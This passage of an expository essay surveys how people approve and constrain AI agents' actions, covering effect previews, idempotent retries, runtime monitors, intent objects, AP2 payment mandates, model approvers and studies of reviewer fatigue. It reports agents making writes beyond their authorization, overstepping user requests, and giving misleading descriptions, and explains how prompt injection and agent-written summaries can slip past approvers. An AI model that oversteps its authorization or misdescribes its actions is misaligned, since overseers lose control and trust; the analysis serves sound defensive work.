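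The theorem allows a predictor that is never wrong but sometimes returns "unknown", which is the role of Weng's uninspectable label. It also allows perfect prediction for restricted kinds of command. For example, a database query that selects accounts by their last login always finishes, and the database can list the matches. An organization that wants reliable previews can give its agents tools limited to such commands instead of an open shell.

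Running a command on a copy of the data shows its effect without anyone having to analyse the command, but the copy has to resemble the real system in every respect that affects the command. For example, if the command downloads a script from a website, the script may change between the trial run and the real one, and the real run may then have a different effect.

### What a before-and-after comparison leaves out

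Previews usually show how a command will change the data, so they miss disclosures, which copy data without changing it. If the deactivation tool also sent the names of idle employees to an outside analytics company, the accounts would still match the preview, which would not show the disclosure. To catch it, the contract has to list outgoing messages as effects, and the software has to monitor the network as well as the database.

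Temporary changes disappear in the same way. Suppose a script makes a folder of personnel files public so that another program can fetch them, and makes it private again a minute later. The folder has the same permissions before and after the script runs, but anybody could have read the files during that minute.

Recording each write separately would reveal both changes. EffectMatch can compare either individual writes or end states, and the choice affects which executions count as violations. Zhang and colleagues repeated one of the task's own writes in 36 runs, and 27 of those runs still ended in the approved state. EffectMatch was comparing end states, so it allowed all 27. That is sensible if the second write only sets a value that is already there, but not if each write sends a customer an email.

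Other consequences happen in systems that the preview doesn't model. Deactivating an account might cause the company's mail system to delete the account's mailbox 30 days later. An administrator looking at a list of accounts can't see this. A contract for one command also doesn't limit effects that add up over several commands.

When an outside service can't hold a change back for inspection, EffectMatch restricts the request beforehand and examines the available evidence afterwards. If the outcome differs from the contract or remains unclear, EffectMatch stops the steps that depend on that outcome, but it can't reverse what has already happened.

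### When the reply never arrives

Sometimes the software can't find out whether the change happened. Suppose the agent sends Thursday's request and the connection drops before the service responds. The service may have deactivated all 212 accounts or none of them.

Deactivating an account twice usually does no more harm than deactivating it once, so the agent could try again. Paying an invoice twice is worse, but a containment check that considers only the proposed change would allow it, because the second payment matches the contract as well as the first one did. Marking the approval as used prevents the duplicate, but if the first request never arrived, the invoice stays unpaid.

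AID-Guard is designed to guarantee either one effect or a certified absence of any effect. It treats the approval as a reservation for a single effect at the provider, which here means the service that carries out the action:

1. Just before sending, the software checks that the request is exactly the approved one and that the relevant data at the provider still meets the approved conditions.
2. It marks the reservation as in use and sends the request with an idempotency key, a label by which the provider recognizes a repeated request and returns the first result instead of acting again.
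3. If no reply arrives, the reservation stays in use and the agent can't get a replacement. The software asks the provider what happened.
4. If the effect occurred, the software records it and closes the reservation.
5. If it didn't occur, the provider permanently cancels the original request. The software can then release the reservation or transfer it to one replacement request.

The cancellation is necessary because a missing request may only be slow. If the software saw no payment and sent a new request under a different key, the original could still arrive a minute later. The guarantee is that the provider carries out at most one effect under each reservation, including the effects of any replacement.

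Tong and colleagues' replacement procedure requires the provider to give each request a stable identity, cancel it in a way that rules out late delivery, report reliably whether it took effect, and keep that record for long enough. If a provider can't do this, AID-Guard leaves the outcome open and neither retries nor replaces the request. Similarly, in *LEANGUARD*, an operation with an unknown outcome keeps its reservation and any quota it used, and the software doesn't retry it automatically.

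Tong and colleagues tried the protocol with the payment company Stripe, in its test mode, and with the email service Resend. In 40 trials, they cancelled a request at the provider and then sent a replacement, and no duplicate occurred. In ten more trials, the software crashed after Stripe cancelled a payment but before recording the cancellation. After restarting, the software would not send a replacement until it had checked with Stripe.

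They also sent Stripe simultaneous requests to confirm and cancel the same payment, 30 times. The cancellation took effect first every time, so these trials didn't test the more dangerous case in which the payment goes through just before the software tries to cancel it.

AID-Guard accepts a batch only if the provider carries it out completely or not at all. Otherwise the software must split it. If the administrator's service deactivates accounts one at a time, the 212 deactivations need 212 reservations. If the connection then drops halfway through, each account has its own record, so the software can look up any deactivations whose outcome is uncertain without repeating the rest.

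## Approving the goal

Under intent binding, the approval record contains only the administrator's goal, which is to lower the licence bill without deactivating any account used in the past 90 days. On Thursday the agent can deactivate the 212 accounts that are still idle and the five that have become idle since Monday, using any commands it chooses, without a new approval.

The rule about recently used accounts is a limit that software can check before each deactivation. The lower bill is this goal's purpose, and it may not show until the next invoice. No single step shows whether the agent will achieve it. Most goals that people give to agents combine a purpose with limits, such as who may receive a message, how much the agent may spend or what must not happen along the way.

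### What a monitor can stop

An old result in computer security explains why limits are easier to enforce. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor knows what the program has done so far. It doesn't know what the program will do next, or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

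- It judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair it.
- Any run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are known as safety properties, and they say that some bad thing never happens. In symbols, let R be the set of runs that the rule allows and σ[..i] the first *i* steps of a run σ. R is a safety property if

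σ ∉ R ⟹ there is an *i* such that σ[..i] followed by any continuation is also outside R.

The administrator's limit fits this definition. If the agent tries to deactivate an account that its owner used yesterday, that step breaks the limit regardless of what happens afterwards, so the monitor can block it.

A monitor can never find that an agent has broken the rule "the bill eventually falls", because however many steps the agent has taken, it could still deactivate an idle account and lower the bill. Even if the agent spends all week reading login records and deactivates nobody, the monitor has no grounds to halt it.

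Adding a deadline can turn a goal into a safety property, but a monitor still cannot ensure that the goal is met. No monitor can enforce the rule that no user may be denied a resource forever, though Schneider notes that the rule becomes a safety property if it sets a maximum waiting time. Similarly, "the bill falls by Friday at 17:00" has a definite moment of failure. But the three conditions are necessary for enforcement, not sufficient. At 17:00 the monitor can halt the agent, which does not lower the bill. The deadline is still useful because the administrator then knows that the work has failed.

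Limits can't replace a purpose, however strict they are. A monitor that enforces a stricter rule than necessary also enforces the original rule, and the strictest possible monitor halts every run immediately, which would protect every account in use but wouldn't save any money. Limits are easy to combine, though. Several monitors on the same run together enforce all of their rules, so a company can add a spending monitor to one that checks recipients without changing either.

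Some limits require the monitor to remember earlier steps. For a budget *B*, it must store the amount *s* spent so far, allow a payment *x* only if *s* + *x* ≤ *B*, and then add *x* to *s*. A monitor that checked each payment separately would allow three payments of €400 under a €1,000 budget, although they total €1,200.

### Why one run cannot reveal a leak

"Do not leak this" fails the condition that a rule must judge each run by itself. Suppose the administrator tells the agent not to reveal who is on parental leave. The agent reads the staff records, finds that an employee named Dana is on leave, and tells Dana's manager that the account will stay active. Whether this message leaks anything depends on what the agent would have done if Dana were not on leave. If it would have sent the same message, the manager learns nothing about the leave, but if it would have deactivated an account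 that had been idle for so long, the manager can infer that Dana is on leave.

In both cases the monitor observes the agent reading the same record and sending the same message. The cases differ in what the agent would have done with a different record, and that run never took place. Schneider points out more generally that whether information flows from one variable to another depends partly on the values the second variable takes in other possible runs.

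Monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule that they can check. Schneider's example forbids sending any message after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" when the program reads a file, and from then on blocks every message. This rule is simple and reliable, but it would also stop the agent from telling the administrator that it had finished.

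A less drastic rule is possible if the system tracks the data. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) call for systems that mark sensitive data when a tool reads it and block any tool call that would send marked data to an unauthorized destination. The marks are a simple form of lineage, a record of what a file or message was made from. They must persist across sessions, because an agent with long-term memory could retrieve one user's private budget today and repeat it to another user next week.

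Tracking is coarse with a language model because anything the model writes after reading Dana's record might depend on it, and nobody can tell which words do. To be safe, the tracker has to mark all of that text, including harmless messages.

The same difficulty arises when somebody asks an agent to choose well. Let *q* be a request, such as finding the best vacuum cleaner under $200, and *d* the reviews that the agent reads. Let δ be added text that has no bearing on which product is best, such as planted praise. Qu and colleagues require that the agent's decision J stay the same with and without it:

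J(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = J(*q*, *d*).

This condition compares two runs, so a monitor watching one purchase can't check it. The planted text might lead the agent to buy a worse vacuum cleaner that still meets every limit on price and seller.

### From a sentence to a check

People state goals in sentences, but a monitor needs definite values to compare, so a system with intent binding first turns the sentence into a structured intent object. This is a record with fields such as the permitted recipients and the maximum amount. The system then compares each proposed action with those fields.

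Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, specify the comparison in detail. Their profile, EBL-Core, was published in September 2026 and defines an intent object with seven parts: the subject, the purpose, the scope, the constraints, the choices left to the agent, the authority behind the request and the period of validity. In their worked example, a treasury department wants to send up to 10,000 units of USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, to a recipient called Alice:

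1. Software records the request as an intent object that names the source account, the recipient, the payment network and the maximum, and that is valid for 1,000 seconds.
2. The agent proposes one complete action: send Alice 7,500 units, with a fee of at most 25.
3. A checker confirms that the object comes from an authorized issuer and is still valid, that the action leaves no value undecided, that it stays within the object's scope and constraints, and that the agent made only the choices left to it.
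4. The checker applies the organization's own policies and looks for the evidence they require. One policy caps transfers at 9,000 units, so a transfer of 9,500 would match the request and still fail.
5. If everything passes, the system issues a grant that works once, for this exact transfer. Changing the recipient to Bob requires a new decision.

EBL-Core therefore gives the agent some freedom in choosing an action, then applies literal binding to the chosen action. It rejects actions whose targets aren't yet fixed, so the administrator's agent would have to replace its 90-day query with specific accounts.

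In tests on this one type of transfer, a sample implementation gave the expected result in all 34 decision cases and all 15 checks on how grants are issued, used and cancelled. In each of 100 other trials, the developers sent 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded.

A pass guarantees that the action corresponds to the intent object. EBL-Core starts only once the object exists and doesn't specify how to interpret the original sentence. Wu, Zhang and colleagues state that a match doesn't establish that the object captures the person's request, or that the action will achieve its purpose. The object has a field for the purpose, but the test in step 3 has no separate condition for it.

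#### The auditor's account

The administrator's request might become this object:

```
purpose        lower the licence bill
may change     active: true → false, on this service
limit          no login in the past 90 days
agent chooses  the accounts and the commands
issued by      the administrator
valid          until Friday 17:00
```

Suppose it is November and one of the idle accounts belongs to an outside auditor, who logs in every March. The account meets the 90-day rule, and deactivating it lowers the bill. The checker passes the deactivation, and a more careful checker would too, because it satisfies every line of the object, even though the auditor won't be able to log in in March.

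The administrator wanted to stop paying for accounts that nobody needs, and used 90 days without a login as the test for that. The test was part of the sentence itself, so a perfect translation would have preserved the mistake. Under effect binding, the administrator would have seen the auditor's account on Monday's list and might have recognized the name. Intent binding may not produce a list, and not having to read one is much of its convenience.

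Structured objects are better at exposing gaps that all requests of the same type share. In the flight booking described by Wu, Liu and colleagues, Alice leaves the price limit unclear and doesn't say whether a connecting flight is acceptable or what the agent should do if no flight qualifies. The agent might relax the departure time instead of asking her. A booking form with fields for the final charge, the number of stops and the fallback would make Alice settle these points beforehand. A form for deactivating accounts could have a field for exceptions, but the administrator would still have to think of the auditor.

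### Payment mandates

Structured objects suit payments because much of a purchase consists of names and numbers. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets an agent shop for a user who isn't there. Lumar (2026), a company that analyses websites, reports that the protocol passed to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, in April 2026. In July, Lumar described AP2's adoption as early pilots and knew of no verified third-party production deployment. AP2 is therefore better evidence of how such a system can work than of how well it works in practice.

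AP2 calls its signed approvals "mandates". According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a checkout mandate covers what the user is buying and a payment mandate covers how the user pays. Either can be closed, applying to one finalized purchase, or open, setting conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find. A user who is present signs the closed mandates directly, much as in the European payment rules. A user who is about to leave signs open mandates, and the agent later signs closed ones for a specific purchase and submits both sets.

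| | Closed mandate | What an open mandate can allow |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | One merchant | Any merchant on a list |
| Amount | One exact amount | Any amount within a range |
| Payment method | One card or account | Any method on a list |
| Goods | One checkout, identified by its hash | Acceptable items in set quantities |
| Date | One date, or immediately | Any date within a range |
| Repetition | One payment | Repeated payments up to a total budget |

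An open payment mandate can also fix any of the payment details in advance, for example by naming a single card.

In one of the documentation's examples, a user wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The quantity and the price translate directly into conditions, but no existing condition covers "near the main stage", so the user would have to approve a list of acceptable ticket types. Developers can define new conditions, but each needs an exact algorithm for evaluating it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires all verification to happen in deterministic code, which rules out asking a language model whether a seat is close enough.

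The conditions can also require a purchase to be complete. If a user asks for a pair of socks and a pair of shoes in either red or blue, a checkout with only the socks fails, and so does one with both the red and the blue shoes. This requirement is still a limit in Schneider's sense, since it applies to each purchase that the agent attempts. It doesn't ensure that the agent ever buys anything.

Like EBL-Core, AP2 doesn't specify how the agent works out what the user wants. The agent has to tell the user how it understood the request, and a display that doesn't rely on a language model shows the mandate before the user signs. The designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads steers it away from its task, so they treat every language model in the system as a potential attacker. If planted text leads the agent to choose a poor product,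 the mandate limits how much the user can lose but doesn't correct the choice.

Even a numeric limit can be mistranslated. AP2 defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, yet one example in its documentation sets the maximum to 100.50. A user who wanted a limit of about $100 and copied the example's format would get a limit of about $1 if the software ignored the fraction. That mistake is on the safe side because it lowers the limit, but entering cents where the software expects dollars would make the limit a hundred times too high.

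#### Who adds up the spending

A range for each payment doesn't limit the total, so AP2 has a separate budget condition for mandates that the agent can use repeatedly. Under the rule in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the new payment plus all earlier payments under the mandate must not exceed the budget, so somebody has to keep a running total.

AP2 divides the checks among several parties. The merchant checks the conditions on the goods. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the user's cards, checks the conditions on the payment, and so does the payment network if one is involved. The provider and the network are therefore responsible for the running total, which the merchant couldn't keep because it sees only its own sales. If the mandate allows cards from two providers, neither provider can keep the full total unless they share it or a network sees both providers' payments.

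At least one implementation doesn't yet do this. Farigate, which sells software that checks agents' actions against their mandates, records the conditions on budgets and repetition as evidence but lists their enforcement as future work. With such a checker, nothing would enforce the budget in the approval record at the commit point unless another party kept the total.

A shopping agent could also use one open mandate to approve several purchases that each meet the mandate's conditions. AP2 therefore forbids the agent to use the mandate again until it receives a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. The agent's own software has to enforce this rule, and because the model could be compromised, ordinary code has to control the signing key and protect the receipts. Credential providers and networks may also reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

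### Letting a model judge the fit

An exact checker can't detect that the auditor's account matters, but a language model might. If it detected that the account belonged to an accounting firm and that somebody had used it every March for five years, it could refer the decision to the administrator before letting the agent proceed, even if nobody had written a rule about auditors.

Auto-review already works partly this way. So does TaskShield, a research system that Qu and colleagues examined. It checks every tool call against the user's stated goal.

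The latest published error rates are from October 2026, when Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 current language models as approvers. The models caught 98% of attacks when trusted software described the proposed call, but only 30% when the agent described it. Even with the trusted description, they refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks. A placeholder left in the test material caused most of those refusals, so the rate would probably be lower for properly written requests. Ordinary traffic contains fewer such borderline cases. Auto-review refused about 1% of the requests in OpenAI's typical set, though this doesn't show how many of its decisions were right.

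These tests are also easier than the case of the auditor's account in one respect. An attack that adds a hidden recipient to an email does something the user never requested, and a model can detect this by comparing the email with the request. Deactivating the auditor's account is what the administrator literally requested, so the judge has to recognize that doing it would not serve the administrator's purpose. A high score against attacks is only weak evidence that the judge can do this.

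The main argument for using a model as the judge is that it can consider information nobody thought to put in a field, including the purpose itself. But the model has the same weaknesses as the agent, which is the main argument against using one. Qu and colleagues point out that TaskShield's checker remains vulnerable to attackers who adapt to it. A model's verdicts are also hard to reproduce. This is partly why EBL-Core rules out hidden model judgments in its checker, since two conforming checkers that receive the same inputs must reach the same decision. A model's opinion would have to be obtained before the check and recorded as an input.

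Much of the risk disappears if the model can only refuse. EBL-Core uses this arrangement for its policies. Let K be the fixed root policy and P an additional policy, and let Allow(K, P) be the set of actions that pass both. Then

Allow(K, P) ⊆ Allow(K, ∅),

so adding P can block actions but never permit new ones. In that position, a model could hold back the auditor's account but couldn't approve a transfer to Bob. An attacker who fooled it would gain nothing beyond what the fixed limits already allowed. Wrong refusals would still delay legitimate work, and the model's approval would add little assurance that the purpose was being served.

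### Goals met with unauthorized changes

An agent can achieve its goal and still do things that nobody approved. Task success usually means that the final state is right, so it doesn't reveal extra changes made along the way. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026) introduced the SABENCH benchmark, which scores task success and extra changes separately.

SABENCH has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a goal condition and a set A of authorized writes, meaning the changes that the agent may make. After a run, a program collects the set W of successful writes, repeats them on a copy of the starting data and checks whether the result meets the goal. Separately, it computes

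W \ A,

the writes that the agent made without authorization. No language model takes part in the scoring. A typical task asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage. If the agent sends the reply and also comments on the linked internal ticket, it meets the goal but has made an unauthorized write.

Eleven models attempted every task, for 2,211 runs in all. They met the goal in 89.2% of the runs and made unauthorized writes in 15.2%. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized write.

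That last figure needs care because 45 of the tasks were deliberately ambiguous. In one of them, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, and two emails fit the description. The agent should ask which one, so SABENCH authorizes no writes and automatically counts the goal as met. The models made a change without asking in 38.8% of runs on the ambiguous tasks, although their instructions told them to ask when a request was unclear. Runs with such a change make up about three quarters of all runs that met the goal but included an unauthorized write. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, only 4.1% of the successful runs included one.

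Goal completion was a poor guide to which models stayed within their authorization:

| Model | Goal met | Unauthorized writes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 completed almost the same share of tasks, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized writes about three times as often. Newer models have since appeared, so the ranking matters less than the finding that models with similar completion rates can differ this much in unauthorized writes.

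Unauthorized writes were also more common when the item in question was linked to other data. They occurred in 9.4% of runs where the item stood alone, 22.1% where it belonged to something larger, such as a series of meetings or an email thread, and 21.0% where related records were spread across several tools. Many company systems have links of this kind.

An approved goal should set its limit as SABENCH does, by listing what the agent may change and treating everything else as unauthorized. The administrator's original goal protected only recently used accounts, so an agent could have met it while also emailing every idle employee's manager. The "may change" line in the intent object rules that out.

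Writing such a list for every task takes a lot of work, and people may disagree about what belongs on it. For example, some users would be glad if the agent updated the internal ticket after replying to the customer. *Task Success Is Not Enough* treats its boundaries as defaults that others can inspect and change. It measures whether a write was authorized, not whether it did harm.

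## What reviewers catch when shown each of the three

A binding can hold an agent to what the approver agreed to, but it can't correct a mistake the approver made while reading. On Monday the administrator might see the query, a list of the 214 accounts it matches, or only a sentence about saving licence fees. The auditor's account appears only in the list, where the administrator has to notice it among 213 others.

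### Four displays of the same request

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. Each volunteer used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half the requests were harmless, and half would have broken a restriction the user had set.

In their main example, a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an approved recipient summary totals only. Later the agent asks to send that recipient a file called `report.csv`. The file name is unremarkable, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows. The volunteers saw such requests in one of these forms:

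- A short description of the action, as in a conventional prompt.
- The exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient.
- The exact arguments, the user's original restriction and a log of everything the agent had done, in time order.
- The same facts as in the log display, organized around the consequence. This display, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, quotes the restriction and then states that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass them to the recipient. It leaves the reviewer to decide whether that breaks the restriction.

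| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Literal binding fixes the exact arguments, and reviewers who saw only those still approved 43.3% of the unsafe requests. In the invoice example, the arguments are accurate but don't show where the file's contents came from. Adding the restriction and the log lowered unsafe approvals to 32.5%. The researchers added both at once, so the study doesn't show which one helped. It also isn't a clean comparison of commands, effects and goals, because no reviewer saw an effect or a goal alone.

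Organizing the facts around the consequence probably helps reviewers catch unsafe requests, but the results are also compatible with no benefit or a small harm. Reviewers approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with that display and 39 of 120 with the log. Each volunteer judged six unsafe requests, so two people who approved everything would contribute 12 unsafe approvals, more than the difference of ten between the displays. Hossain and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between scenarios. They estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points in unsafe approvals. Given the data and the model's assumptions, the true difference has a 95% chance of lying between a reduction of 19.7 points and an increase of 3.8 (the 95% credible interval).

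It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display, perhaps because a single sentence can't convey a history that passes through several files.

The reviewers were unpaid volunteers from social media communities, and they reviewed a fixed set of invented scenarios. The researchers didn't register their analysis in advance. The even split between harmless and unsafe requests may matter more, because frequent unsafe requests give reviewers a reason to keep reading, whereas nearly every request in ordinary work is harmless.

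### What you see is what you sign

Anyone who signs a document should see what the signature covers, a principle known in computer security as "what you see is what you sign". A digital signature covers whatever data the software passes along, so a compromised program could show the user one payment and obtain a signature for another. Hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to a cryptocurrency account, reduce this risk by showing the payment on their own screens.

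Weng explains that the principle is harder to apply to agents. In many products the agent writes the description that the user approves, so the component that may have gone wrong also explains the action. A payment is also readable almost as it stands, while a shell command may need decoding before anyone can tell what it does.

An agent's description can mislead even when the agent isn't compromised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists honest mistakes among the causes of dangerous actions, such as an agent assuming a shared resource is only for testing. If that agent wrote the approval text, the text would repeat the mistake.

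A trusted display avoids this because software outside the agent's control writes the text from the actual call. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests, showing each request both as the agent's description and as a trusted card built from the call. The models caught 98% of attacks with the card, compared with 30% with the description. In one attack, the user wanted to email a report to their boss, and the agent's call also sent a copy to an outside address, which its description left out. All 15 models approved the email when shown the description and refused it when shown the card.

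Every model did better with the card, including the model that did best with the descriptions, where it caught only 52% of attacks. Better judgment could not have made the descriptions work as well as the card, because one attack had exactly the same description as a harmless request.

The models refused no harmless requests when shown the agent's description and 16% when shown the card. They attributed 88 of the 103 refusals to placeholder text from the test material, which the card displayed and the description left out. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. The higher rate is an accident of the test, but a display that reveals more will also give reviewers more to object to in ordinary use.

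Kodathala and colleagues tested only models, not people. The closest human evidence comes from *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), in which 303 participants worked through realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the deception. Li, Dai and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the work and take little effort to verify.

### Whether to show the agent's explanation

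A trusted card can still include the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. Removing the box changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any of the 15 models. But Kodathala and colleagues also simulated an approver who believes whatever the agent writes. Attacks on that approver succeeded 54% of the time when the card included the box, the same rate as with the agent's description alone, and 5% of the time when the box was removed. Nobody has measured how many people behave like the simulated approver.

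Anthropic shows Claude Code's automated approver the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool output, the approver did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what users had authorized.

Anthropic also tried showing the approver only the tool calls, without the user's messages. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because an approver that doesn't see the goal of a command can recognize a deletion but can't tell whether anybody wanted it.

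Seeing the goal causes a different kind of error. The version that reads the user's messages missed 17% of 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a set of proposed code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

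### Accurate displays that people approve anyway

A truthful description of the effect doesn't guarantee a refusal either. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount involved.

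Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the overreach. About a third let the assistant read their recent bank transactions, and 88% let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, because Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, and some people may have welcomed the phone call. But an administrator who relies on approval to keep an agent within its original request can't assume an accurate preview will be enough.

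Reviewers can also miss a problem and feel sure there isn't one. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people completing programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained silent defects, and they were often highly confident when they missed a defect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that sets out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, which is close to showing the goal. Their 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

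The same could happen with a summary of consequences. If the software that generates it missed the raw invoice rows, a clear statement about the attachment might reassure a reviewer who would have found the rows in the log. Hossain and colleagues didn't test wrong summaries, though they recommend doing so. Their display links each statement to the recorded events behind it, so a reviewer can check it without reading the whole log.

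### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test of attention to individual commands, though the company has a product to promote. The study had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automated approver blocked 89% of the same commands.

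In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers who saw exact arguments refused 56.7% of the unsafe requests. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as their attention declined. The two studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, so developers may be more careful with real work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

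Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. This suggests that people read plans and have opinions about them. It doesn't show that they catch more dangers in plans, since a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach. Some products ask for approval of both plans and actions. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin has users approve a plan first and the resulting code changes later.

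Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 115 practitioners in which 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. A product that offers a standing grant after ten identical approvals could therefore be basing a permanent permission on clicks the user made without paying attention.

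Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Developers who had heard of security incidents or bad practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%).

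Developers who inspected diffs, which show the exact lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve actions without scrutiny for four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. A diff shows an effect, so this is mild evidence for showing effects to reviewers, but cautious people may also be more inclined to read diffs.

People get used to diffs too. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. The code may have improved, which would justify some of the change. A general drift towards leniency is a less likely explanation, because approval of human-written code in the same projects fell.

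### The cost in time and prompts

A fuller display takes longer to read. Suppose that ten of 1,000 requests are unsafe and that reviewers otherwise behave as they did in Hossain and colleagues' study. They would approve about 5.5 of the unsafe requests with the short description and 2.4 with the consequence display. With the consequence display, they would also refuse about 58 more harmless requests and, at the median times, spend 4.7 more hours deciding. The extra refusals and time may be justified for bank transfers but not for edits to a draft.

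The number of prompts depends on how much one approval covers. Approving commands one at a time produces the most prompts. Weng's program, which prompts whenever it finds a danger or can't determine what a command does, would interrupt the user for 95.9% of the ordinary commands in its test. Kodathala and colleagues' simulated office work, where only consequential calls needed approval, averaged 0.75 prompts per task.

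An effect preview can replace many prompts with one. If the service asked about each deactivation separately, the auditor's account might come up as the 150th prompt, after most people have stopped reading. A single list of all 214 accounts avoids repeated clicking, but the administrator still has to read 214 lines. Software could make this easier by listing unusual accounts first, such as those with a login every March.

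Approving a goal or a general rule should need the fewest prompts, but people are reluctant to decide in advance. One group in Yan's study wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could set each category to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The average number of prompts fell from 18.0 to 10.9. Total decision time, including the time spent writing the rules, fell only from 142.1 to 128.8 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance.

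Participants who wrote rules saw fewer prompts, but this didn't make them more careful. They approved 66.8% of the prompts that concerned overreach, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on everything. The comparison isn't exact, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts, and Yan later recruited extra participants for the rule-writing group alone. Even counting the actions that "never" rules blocked automatically, the share of overreach stopped was 20.1 percentage points lower in the rule-writing group.

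People turn off approval prompts if they become too tedious. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

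## What happens to an approval when the agent changes its plan

Agents seldom finish a long task with their original plan. They replan, or revise their remaining steps, when, for example, a request fails, a record is missing or a reviewer says no. The administrator's approval doesn't change when the plan does, and whether it still covers the new steps depends on what it was bound to.

### Rewritten commands

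Suppose the clean-up takes ten commands, and the administrator has approved the exact text of each. On Thursday the agent learns that the service accepts at most 100 accounts per request, so it splits one command for 214 accounts into three. The same people would lose access, but the administrator hasn't approved any of the three new commands, so under literal binding the agent needs three new approvals.

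If each of the ten steps has an independent 20% chance of being rewritten, the chance that all ten approvals remain valid is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. On average, the administrator would have to review two rewritten steps.

Real steps depend on one another, which changes both figures. If a single event with a 20% chance rewrote the whole plan, all ten approvals would survive 80% of the time. More often one broken step disturbs the steps after it. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, shows that when one of *n* steps breaks at random, the agent has to recheck an average of

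1 + R/*n*

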